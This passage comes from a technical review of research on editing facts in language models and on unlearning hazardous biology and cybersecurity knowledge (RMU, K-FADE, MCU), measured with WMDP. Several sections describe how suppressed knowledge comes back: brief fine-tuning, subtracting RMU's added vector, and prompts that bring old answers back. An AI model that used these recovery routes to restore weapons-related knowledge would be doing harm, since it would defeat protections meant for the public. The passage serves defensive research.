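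The mask contains no information about the unseen facts, so the model must have kept the old answers for them. For ROME, this is partly true by construction, because the method changes only one matrix. The edited matrix, W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, also still contains the original W as a term. Anything that disrupts the added term but leaves most of W intact is likely to restore much of the old value.

That may also be why Holmov and colleagues could reverse over 90 percent of edits with a cruder method, zeroing the 30 percent of weights that ROME had changed most. The trained masks needed far fewer weights, and most of them were not among those ROME had changed most.

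To see how the edits worked, the researchers measured how much each component added to an answer's score in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP added 4.55 to the new answer's score, about 35 times what that MLP had added to the old answer's score before the edit. Attention in later layers also added far more than usual. In Llama-3.2, the edited layer gave a modest boost, and the large increase in attention's contribution came later, at layers 19 to 21. Later MLPs behaved much as they did for unedited facts. The mask removed the extra contribution from attention in both models and left most of the MLP activity in place.

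Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit writes an unusually strong signal to the stream and that later attention picks it up at the expense of the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 4.5 percent before editing, while ROME's new answers had 87 percent afterwards. This is unsurprising because ROME chooses v* to make the new answer as probable as it can with every later layer running, which favours a vector strong enough to outweigh whatever those layers contribute. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2, where the new answers were about eight times as probable as the old ones had been but still had an average probability of only 0.02 percent.

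In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in smaller models by a different method. They identified which components a model uses to recall a fact and compared them before and after an edit. In one example, an attention head in GPT-2 copied the word "controller" from the subject before the edit. After ROME changed the answer to "Intel", the same head extracted "Intel" from that position. Yao and colleagues also suspected that edits add signals without altering what the model has stored.

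Holmov and colleagues then applied the ROME mask during editing instead of afterward, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They infer that edits need the masked weights. That is a little strong, since more than a third of edits still succeeded. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison, because removing any tenth of a matrix might hinder editing. But the drop was large and occurred across all the kinds of relation tested, which suggests that ROME has few good alternatives to these weights.

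The study tests two closely related methods on one dataset of short factual statements, in models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. The blocking test covers only ROME. Other kinds of editors, such as those that train a second network to compute the weight changes, might leave less of the old fact behind.

Within those limits, the experiment supports the persistence claim, because the old fact survives alongside the new one. It doesn't show that an additive stream makes that persistence unavoidable. ROME and MEMIT optimize for the new answer, and neither objective rewards removing the old one. A method that found and changed every component contributing to the old answer might remove the old fact, even with the same stream.

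### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Sometimes an edited model returns to its old answer without any further change to its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but reverts to the old one when certain text comes first. In their example, they used ROME to edit an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 so that it would name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but it reverted to Biden when the prompt began by asking whether Joe Biden was the president.

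They tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. With the Wikipedia summary, the old answer returned in 72.5 percent of cases for AlphaEdit and 70.3 percent for PMET, two later relatives of MEMIT, compared with about 55 percent for ROME and 53 percent for MEMIT. With the question, it returned in about 35 to 39 percent of cases for all four methods.

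These percentages overstate how often a typical edit fails, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem. All three kinds of text also mention the old answer, so the model could be copying it from the prompt, as a model that had never learned the old fact might.

However, the researchers' analysis of the model's internals suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. In the early layers, the opening text slowed the build-up of the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer hardly built up there. Certain attention heads in later layers added the old answer at the end of the prompt. Xie and colleagues traced this to particular directions in those heads' output matrices, and they say these directions encode the original knowledge. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights, so they leave these matrices unchanged.

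## What one edit does to other facts

An edit can fail to make the other changes that the new fact implies, or it can change unrelated facts. A method that prevents one of these failures can make the other more likely.

A table could store the answer to every possible question in its own row. Replacing Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak in the row for "Who is the British prime minister?" would then change no other answer. This avoids unwanted effects, but the row for "Who is married to the British prime minister?" would still contain "Carrie Johnson", which is now wrong. Fully independent answers would always have this problem, so modularity alone can't be the goal. A better design would store only basic facts separately, such as who holds an office and who is married to whom, and combine them to answer questions.

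### Consequences that fail to follow

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a test with six kinds of follow-up question. One of its example edits adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince.

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
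| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name) |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

The first four criteria concern changes that should follow from the edit, while preservation and relation specificity concern facts that should survive it.

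Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. They counted only successful edits and questions about facts the model already knew. Average scores still ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Models handled aliases well but often got other consequences of an edit wrong, especially for famous subjects, which have many more connected facts. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model got 53.8 percent of logical generalizations right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for famous ones.

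The old answer's survival explains only a minority of these failures. In samples of ROME's errors on three models, the output was the original answer in only 20 to 27 percent of cases. In the rest, it was a statement that the answer was unknown, a wrong name, or irrelevant text.

The best results came from simply putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, but it often failed to do so when the fact was edited into its weights.

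Scores have since risen, but on a different version of the test. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made 839 edits about popular subjects, in batches of ten. For each edit, every method was given a list of related facts to change or preserve, so the results are not comparable with those from 2023. The paper's method, JNO, plans the corrections for a fact and its consequences together and rejects edits that look likely to fail.

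| Score on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | ROME | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 53.8% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Subject aliasing | 58.2% | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | 36.1% | 55.7% | 72.4% |

JNO has a separate term for each kind of failure. One discourages very different corrections for facts with similar keys, and removing it lowered logical generalization to 61.2 percent. A second limits the size of corrections for keys that resemble those of protected facts, and removing it lowered relation specificity to 56.1 percent. With both terms, more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong on each criterion in the table.

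### Using an edited fact in a chain

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested questions that require two to four facts in sequence. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model must then say where the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered. Watt worked for the university, so the answer should change from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing.

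Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5 percent of questions that depend on a chain of facts. After editing with ROME, it gave the correct new answer to only 7.4 percent. Yet for 84.6 percent of the questions, it could recall every fact in the chain when asked about each one separately. Prompting the edited model to write out its reasoning raised the score to 19.9 percent.

Methods that write facts into MLP weights still do badly on newer models. The table below shows results reported in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Another language model judged the answers. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers made 90 edits at once and then measured general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

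| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, two steps | Llama-3.1-8B, four steps | Qwen-2.5-7B, two steps | Qwen-2.5-7B, four steps | MMLU, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 72.0% |
| MEMIT | 10.3% | 3.5% | 31.3% | 18.5% | 70.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 5.0% | 31.3% | 13.5% | 72.3% |
| CODE | 67.0% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| CaKE | 69.3% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 39.4% |

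CaKE trains the model on invented questions that require the new fact as one step in a chain. It scored highest on chained questions but badly damaged Qwen's general ability. Li and colleagues' method, CODE, begins with a story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the Eiffel Tower and rebuild it in Rome. The model answers questions with the story in its prompt and is then trained to answer the same way without it. CODE preserved general ability much better, but a single edit took more than nine minutes on one graphics card. In a batch of 90, each edit took 55 seconds.

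AlphaEdit is designed to protect existing facts better than MEMIT does, but it was hardly better, and sometimes worse, on questions that chain the new fact with others. Making an edit more selective evidently doesn't teach the model to use the new fact.

This may be partly because a chained question uses components that a direct question does not. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced how GPT-2 Large works out the language associated with Crytek, a game developer. When the prompt mentioned Crytek's game *Crysis 2* instead, the model had to identify the company first, and it used additional components, mostly in the middle and late layers. An editor that targets the word "Crytek" in an early layer can easily miss these components. The longer question does not contain the name, so later layers, whose weights the edit has not changed, may have to retrieve the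 fact. That would fit the persistence claim, since an unedited path would still supply the old answer.

Zhao and colleagues then restricted training to the components they had identified. With their method, GPT-J answered 59.3 percent of chain questions correctly, compared with 23.2 percent with ROME and 56.3 percent with CaKE. On this model, targeting the components was only slightly better than CaKE, which trains on chains. The ROME figure is higher than the one from 2023 partly because the tests differ.

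Some edited models also give the new answer and then retract it. Li and colleagues observed this in up to 30 percent of AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3.1-8B in single-fact tests. They blame overwriting facts in isolation, because an unedited Qwen model, forced to begin its reply with the new fact, went on to contradict it in 95.6 percent of cases. This is weak evidence, since the unedited model still contained the old fact and was right to correct a false statement. It is more informative that adding the explanatory story lowered the rate to 6.6 percent. A model is much less likely to contradict a surprising fact when that fact can be reconciled with the others it contains.

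### Changes that should not happen

An edit is especially likely to disturb other facts about the same subject. In an example from *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), ROME edits a model so that it gives the citizenship of Marco Reus, a German footballer, as British. The edited model also gives answers connected with Britain when asked about his wife and other matters.

This happens because ROME takes the key from the last token of the subject's name. In a prompt such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of", that token comes before the words that specify the property, so the model has not yet processed them. Every prompt that begins with the name therefore produces nearly the same key and receives nearly the whole correction. Liu and colleagues instead edit a later layer at the last token of the relation ("of" in this prompt), where the model has information about both the person and the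 property. This reduces the overlap between prompts about the same person, but prompts about other people's citizenship have similar keys at that position, so they needed an extra term to keep those people's answers unchanged.

Edits can also disturb facts about unrelated subjects. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed a way to predict which ones, called CLaRE. It runs the model on each fact's prompt, up to the last of the layers that editors usually change, and records the residual stream at the last token of the subject. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

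CLaRE(i, j) = hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

The researchers selected 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. Using each of five editing methods, they edited one fact in each pair and measured the effect on the other. They measured damage by the distance between the model's full logit vectors before and after the edit, and by the change in the original answer's log probability.

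They then compared the ranking of pairs by CLaRE score with the ranking by damage. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. CLaRE's correlations ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92 across all models, editors and measures. Those of GradSim, an earlier method, ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. GradSim compares gradients, the directions in which training on each fact would change the weights. According to *ChainEdit* (2025), researchers used GradSim to study beneficial ripple effects, so it was not originally meant to predict unwanted damage.

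Damage varies greatly from fact to fact, and the overlap between the facts' vectors, measured before the edit, predicts much of that variation. This is good evidence that facts interfere because their vectors overlap, and not merely because they share a stream.

The correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would work on random pairs. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of damage from AlphaEdit. Most random pairs probably affect each other very little, so a random sample would contain many near-ties, and noise would largely determine their order. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so damage of 1, 2 and 3 gives the same result as damage of 1, 2 and 300. Neither measure shows whether the model's answer changed.

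The correlation also doesn't establish that similarity in the stream causes the damage. How much a ROME edit leaks into other facts depends on how much their keys overlap with the edited fact's key. Facts with similar stream vectors usually have similar keys, so CLaRE may work because it indirectly measures key overlap. A useful follow-up would compare facts whose stream vectors are similar but whose keys are not.

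Huang and colleagues examined keys directly. Across five editors on GPT-J, edited models gave the right new answer for an average of 62.5 percent of the related facts that should have changed. They also lost 64.7 percent of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same, and they lost these facts more often when their keys were closer to the edited key. For facts that should have changed, moderately similar keys helped, but very similar keys could hurt when the facts needed different new answers. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that overlap can spread an edit both to facts that should change and to facts that should not.

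### Many edits in a row

Keeping a model up to date takes many edits, and their small side effects can accumulate. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four methods. The norm of each edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) grew under every method while the rest of the model stayed fixed, and performance on general language tasks declined.

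Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain how this growth can feed on itself. In the simplest version of ROME's update, where C is the identity matrix, an edit replaces the value stored for key k and changes nothing at right angles to k. The squared norm of the matrix therefore becomes

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v\*‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

Here Wk is the old value and v\* is the new one. The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the experiments, new values were usually longer, and the gap widened as the norm grew, so each edit tended to make the next one larger. If every edit raised the squared norm by 0.5 percent, the squared norm would be about 7 times its original size after 400 edits and 147 times after 1,000.

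On Llama 3, MEMIT's performance collapsed after about 400 edits and AlphaEdit's after about 4,000. Liu and colleagues propose norm anchoring, which rescales each new value to a typical length measured in the unedited model. It delayed MEMIT's collapse to about 1,500 edits and AlphaEdit's to beyond 21,000, with almost no loss of success on single edits. The table gives Llama 3's results on CounterFact after 20,877 edits.

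| Condition | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rephrasing | Original answer kept for other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7% | 9% | 90% |
| MEMIT | 51% | 51% | 49% |
| AlphaEdit | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| Norm anchoring | 98% | 83% | 60% |

MEMIT's row is consistent with a model whose answers no longer depend on the subject. If the model preferred the same one of two answers for every prompt, the first two percentages would be equal and the third would be 100 minus that value. Norm anchoring avoids this breakdown, but the model still answers correctly for far fewer other subjects than before editing.

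The residual stream helps spread this kind of damage. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 XL before and after 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17. After the edits, the stream vectors kept their usual length up to that layer, but by layer 40 they were only about half as long as before. Their direction had also changed. Simple classifiers that could identify which layer an original vector came from began to fail just after the edited layer. Later components were therefore receiving unfamiliar input, regardless of the text's subject. One edit is usually too small to cause this, but thousands of edits to one matrix can disturb the input to every later component. Norm anchoring prevents much of the damage by controlling the size of each write, while leaving the shared stream in place.

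Spreading an edit over several layers, as MEMIT does, introduces further errors, because an early layer's share of the correction may not have the intended effect by the time it reaches the last edited layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* that these errors grow with the distance between the layers, the number of edits in a batch and the length of the editing sequence. Updating only the boundary layers improved editing performance by an average of 35.6 percent.

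### Protecting existing facts with AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit tries to keep an edit from affecting other facts by confining the change to directions orthogonal to those facts' keys. Suppose the columns of a matrix K0 are the keys of the facts to preserve. A change Δ to the MLP's output matrix leaves their values intact if ΔK0 = 0. AlphaEdit therefore constructs a projection matrix P that removes the part of any key in the span of the protected keys and keeps the rest. Since PK0 = 0, any change of the form ΔP leaves the protected values unchanged.

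Let K contain the new keys, R their corrections, and Kp the keys from earlier edits. As Huang and colleagues write the problem, the editor minimizes

‖ΔPK − R‖² + ‖ΔPKp‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The three terms measure how far the edit misses its targets, how much it disturbs earlier edits, and how large the change is. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula that Park, Kim and Jo (2025) quote in *SUIT*:

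ΔP = RKᵀP(KpKpᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

For one edit with key k\* and no earlier edits, a different key k receives the following share of the correction that reaches k\*:

s = (k\*ᵀPk) / (k\*ᵀPk\*)

This is ROME's leak with P in place of C⁻¹. If k is a protected key, Pk is zero and nothing leaks.

But the guarantee covers only keys within the protected space, and protecting those facts can increase the damage to others. Suppose each key has three numbers, and the protected facts use only the first two. An edited key of (0.6, 0, 0.8) and an unprotected key of (0, 0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.64, so without protection 64 percent of the correction would leak to the unprotected key. P reduces both keys to (0, 0, 0.8), which makes them identical and raises the leak to 100 percent.

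If the protected keys span the whole space, no unused direction remains and P is zero, which blocks every edit. In practice, an editor has to treat rarely used directions as free, so the protection is approximate. AlphaEdit can barely change the value of an edited key that lies almost entirely within the protected space.

AlphaEdit left MMLU scores almost unchanged after 90 edits and lasted about ten times as long as MEMIT under sequential edits. But on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit lost 71.2 percent of nearby facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 65.9 percent for ROME. A general-knowledge test like MMLU may not include the facts closest to a particular edit, which are most at risk.

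### Narrower edits and sparse memories

Park and colleagues point out that AlphaEdit constrains the weight change but not the key and correction used to calculate it. Their method, SUIT, constrains both. It first collects the keys of 10,000 subjects and finds the directions that account for most of their combined squared length. Many subjects share these directions, which may represent general properties such as being a proper noun. SUIT removes them from the edited key to make it more specific to the subject.

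For the correction, SUIT looks for two directions in the stream, one for the old answer and one for the new, and swaps the stream's values along them. For example, if the stream's value is 9 along the "Google" direction and 2 along the "Apple" direction, and the two directions are at right angles, the edit changes these values to 2 and 9. Unlike ROME, SUIT explicitly weakens the old answer's signal at the edited position, though later layers could still supply that answer themselves.

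Huang and colleagues compared SUIT with AlphaEdit after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. SUIT's narrower edits left more unrelated facts intact, raising specificity from 65.6 to 73.9 percent. But they did little to make the model's other answers consistent with the new facts. On RippleEdits, SUIT scored 61.6 percent for logical generalization, only about one point higher than AlphaEdit.

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on a memory layer, which replaces an MLP with a large table of slots, each with its own key and value. For each token, the layer retrieves the few slots whose keys match best and adds a combination of their values to the residual stream. To teach the model new facts, the method updates only the slots that the layer retrieves often for the new text but rarely for ordinary text.

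Lin and colleagues compared sparse memory fine-tuning with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, when all three methods had learned the new facts to about the same degree. The score fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse memory fine-tuning. The memory layer writes to an ordinary residual stream, so the difference must come from which parameters the training changed.

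The method needs a model with memory layers, which most language models lack. Facts that share slots can still interfere with each other, and the choice of slots protects only knowledge used in the sample of ordinary text. Writing a fact into a few slots also doesn't train the model to reason with it, so developers would probably still need training like that in CODE or CaKE to get the model to infer the fact's consequences.

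## Removing hazardous knowledge after training

Editing replaces one answer with another, but a developer who wants a model to forget how to make a biological weapon has no new answer to give it and no complete list of the facts to remove. Much of the research on this problem measures success with the benchmark from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and compares new methods with the method introduced in that paper.

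WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The final version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it, resembles it or forms part of it. To check whether these questions are a fair substitute, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

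The aim is to bring a model's WMDP score close to 25 percent without lowering its MMLU score. The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to other abilities.

### How RMU works

Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disrupts the residual stream when the model reads hazardous text.

1. The researchers pick a layer and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training.
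2. On forget data, they train the model to make the stream at that layer equal to cu, where c is a large number. The forget data are biology papers and documents about hacking, not the WMDP questions themselves.
3. On retain data, which are Wikipedia articles, they train the model to keep the stream at that layer as it was.

Write h(t) for the stream at token t and h₀(t) for its value in the original model. RMU minimizes

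L = (mean of ‖h(t) − cu‖² over forget tokens) + α × (mean of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens)

where α sets how much the retain data count. Nothing in this loss refers to what the weights contain. RMU also changes weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

The table gives the original results for three open models, before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
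|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three other methods lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP scores less than RMU did, and they lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. Researchers still use RMU as a baseline. For example, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) gets lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores on two small models.

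RMU caused some damage that is not visible in the overall MMLU score. It left Zephyr-7B's scores in college biology and college computer science intact but greatly lowered those in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget data. Li and colleagues had collected retain data on neighbouring subjects, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, which were less likely to reteach the knowledge being removed. The overlap claim predicts this kind of difficulty.

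### A long vector that drowns out the rest

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 research note, reports that on hazardous prompts, the residual stream of Zephyr-7B after RMU resembles the original model's until layer 8, where its length suddenly jumps. The model has learned to add one long vector to the stream when the text is hazardous, and it then produces gibberish.

A single vector can have such a large effect because later components receive a normalized stream. If the vector is at right angles to the stream and ten times as long, every later component receives the original content at about a tenth of its usual strength until something subtracts the vector.

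In the note, removing an estimate of this vector from the stream made the model coherent again and restored about 71 percent of the biology performance it had lost on WMDP and about 45 percent of the lost cybersecurity performance. Based on the scores in the table, that puts accuracy at about 54 percent in biology and 35 percent in cybersecurity.

If training had driven the forget loss to zero, the stream would have contained only the long vector cu on hazardous text, and removing it would have left nothing to recover. Removing it did recover some performance, so training must have stopped well short of zero loss. RMU also did some damage beyond adding the vector, since much of the lost performance did not return. The researchers suspect that neurons which used to respond usefully to hazardous text now write this vector instead, but their early tests were inconclusive.

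In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to add a vector that represents a concept, such as truthfulness, instead of a random vector. This lowered Zephyr-7B's combined WMDP score from 54.4 to 28.2 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for a random vector, and the model also did better on a test of truthfulness. When they instead trained the model to remove whatever the stream contained along a random direction, the WMDP score was 50.2 percent. Evidently, adding a long vector in almost any direction can hide the knowledge, even though a single random direction holds very little of it.

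### Testing what the weights still hold

Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick the right answer from an RMU model's internal activity. The probe did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a probe can miss knowledge that is in the weights but absent from the model's activity. Other researchers had already used hand-written prompts to get hazardous answers from RMU models.

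Deeb and Roger define erasure by asking what would change if a fact were different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 and the training data said so. After true erasure, the weights in the two cases should not differ in any predictable way, so nobody could work out the year from them. In information theory, this means that the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

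I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the right answer.

Calculating this quantity for a language model is impractical, so they use a test that approximates it. They start with facts that share almost no information, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then fine-tune the model on some of these facts and ask about the others. Learning the year of one event doesn't help with the year of another, so if the model now answers correctly, its weights must still have held the other years after unlearning. Measuring how fast a model relearns facts is less conclusive, because the fine-tuning may be teaching it those facts again.

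The result is a recovery rate, where both models have had the same fine-tuning:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the other facts) / (original model's accuracy on the other facts)

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on forget data while lowering it on retain data. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained questions fell by at most 5 percent. For facts the model learned in pretraining, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the recovery rate was above 88 percent for every method.

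This measure somewhat overstates recovery, because a model can get answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 60 percent and the unlearned one recovers to 53, the recovery rate is 88 percent. But with four options per question, guessing alone scores 25 percent, so the unlearned model has regained only 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80 percent. A model that had lost all of the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 42 percent. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge had survived.

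Deeb and Roger checked that their test can detect hidden knowledge by trying it on a model known to contain some. They taught the birthdays of invented people to the first half of the model's layers. They then froze those layers, which kept the knowledge in place, and trained the second half to stop giving some of the birthdays. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35 percent, but it was back at 83 percent after the held-out-fact test. The test could still miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts might not uncover the others.

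The need to protect other knowledge in the same weights was not the main reason that facts survived unlearning in Deeb and Roger's experiments. They tested this by making the unlearning stronger and accepting more damage. With RMU, the dates of events remained recoverable even when accuracy on retained questions had dropped to 25 percent. Knowledge often returned even when they left out the retain loss.

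How the model had learned a fact mattered much more. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35 percent, though RMU's stayed high. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on the same test, so the two more successful methods may have left very little of that knowledge. The residual stream was the same for facts learned in pretraining, so it can't explain why those were so much harder to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes than pretraining does, but they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

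### Gauss-Newton unlearning

Newer methods are better at preserving a model's other behaviour. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, introduced K-FADE, which changes the weights by

θ_new = θ + ηG⁻¹g

Here g is the direction in weight space that most rapidly lowers the probability of the forget data, and η sets the size of the step. The matrix G measures how much a change in the weights alters the model's output on retain data. For a small change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new output is about ½δᵀGδ, where KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Multiplying by G⁻¹ shifts the change towards weights that have little effect on the output on retain data, much as C⁻¹ does for keys in ROME.

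For example, suppose a model has two weights that are equally useful for suppressing the forget data, but output on the retain data is 100 times as sensitive to the first, so G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing both weights by 0.5 gives a KL divergence of about 12.6. Changing the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.99 suppresses the forget data just as much, but gives a divergence of about 0.5.

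McKinney and colleagues compared K-FADE with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to give harmless but fluent replies on hazardous topics. The last column shows how much each method changed the model's replies to ordinary instructions.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
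| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

The methods do about equally well on WMDP, and K-FADE changes ordinary replies the least. But with every method, brief fine-tuning on related documents restored nearly all of the biology performance. For RMU and ELM, even Wikipedia articles were enough. Brief training on general articles could hardly have taught a model specialized virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

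The researchers also saved the weight change each method had made and added it again after the fine-tuning. This restored some of the suppression, especially with K-FADE. A company that keeps control of its model could restore unlearning this way with little compute, but the technique offers no protection once anyone can download the weights. The result also suggests that the update and the knowledge are largely separate, since fine-tuning can undo the suppression and the same update can partly restore it.

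McKinney and colleagues say they aim to make certain outputs less likely while changing others as little as possible. They don't claim to have erased the knowledge, and they consider a score near chance on WMDP a poor measure of unlearning.

### Changing the minor directions

To investigate why unlearned knowledge returns so easily, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied the activity of MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation across the forget data. Common unlearning methods mainly changed activity along these directions and left activity along the many minor ones almost unchanged.

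For each direction, the researchers calculated how much of the change fine-tuning reversed:

recovery ratio = (value after unlearning − value after fine-tuning) / (value after unlearning − original value)

If a value starts at 10, falls to 2 and returns to 9.5, it has regained 7.5 of the 8 points it lost, a ratio of about 94 percent. Ratios for dominant directions were often above 90 percent, while those for minor directions were much lower.

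Xiao and colleagues also derived an approximate formula by treating the network as linear near its current weights. The recovery ratio is about

1 − exp(−aσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the amount of fine-tuning and a is a constant. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 95 percent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

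Many of the removed facts share the dominant directions. This may be why training on some of them brings back the others, since reversing a shared change restores all the facts it removed.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from recorded activity before calculating the forget loss, which pushes training to make its changes elsewhere. They combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients. They applied both to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the MLPs to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones. The last column gives accuracy on the held-out facts after Deeb and Roger's test.

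| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity after unlearning | After fine-tuning on other removed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
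| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU alone barely improved RMU, and CIR made the larger difference when used with MLP Breaking. But combining all three reduced accuracy after fine-tuning to 31.6 percent, not far above chance, and barely lowered the MMLU score. The model still had its ordinary residual stream, so the stream doesn't make suppressed knowledge as easy to recover as it was in earlier experiments. However, resisting one test doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased, and a different kind of fine-tuning might recover more of it.

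### Well-connected facts

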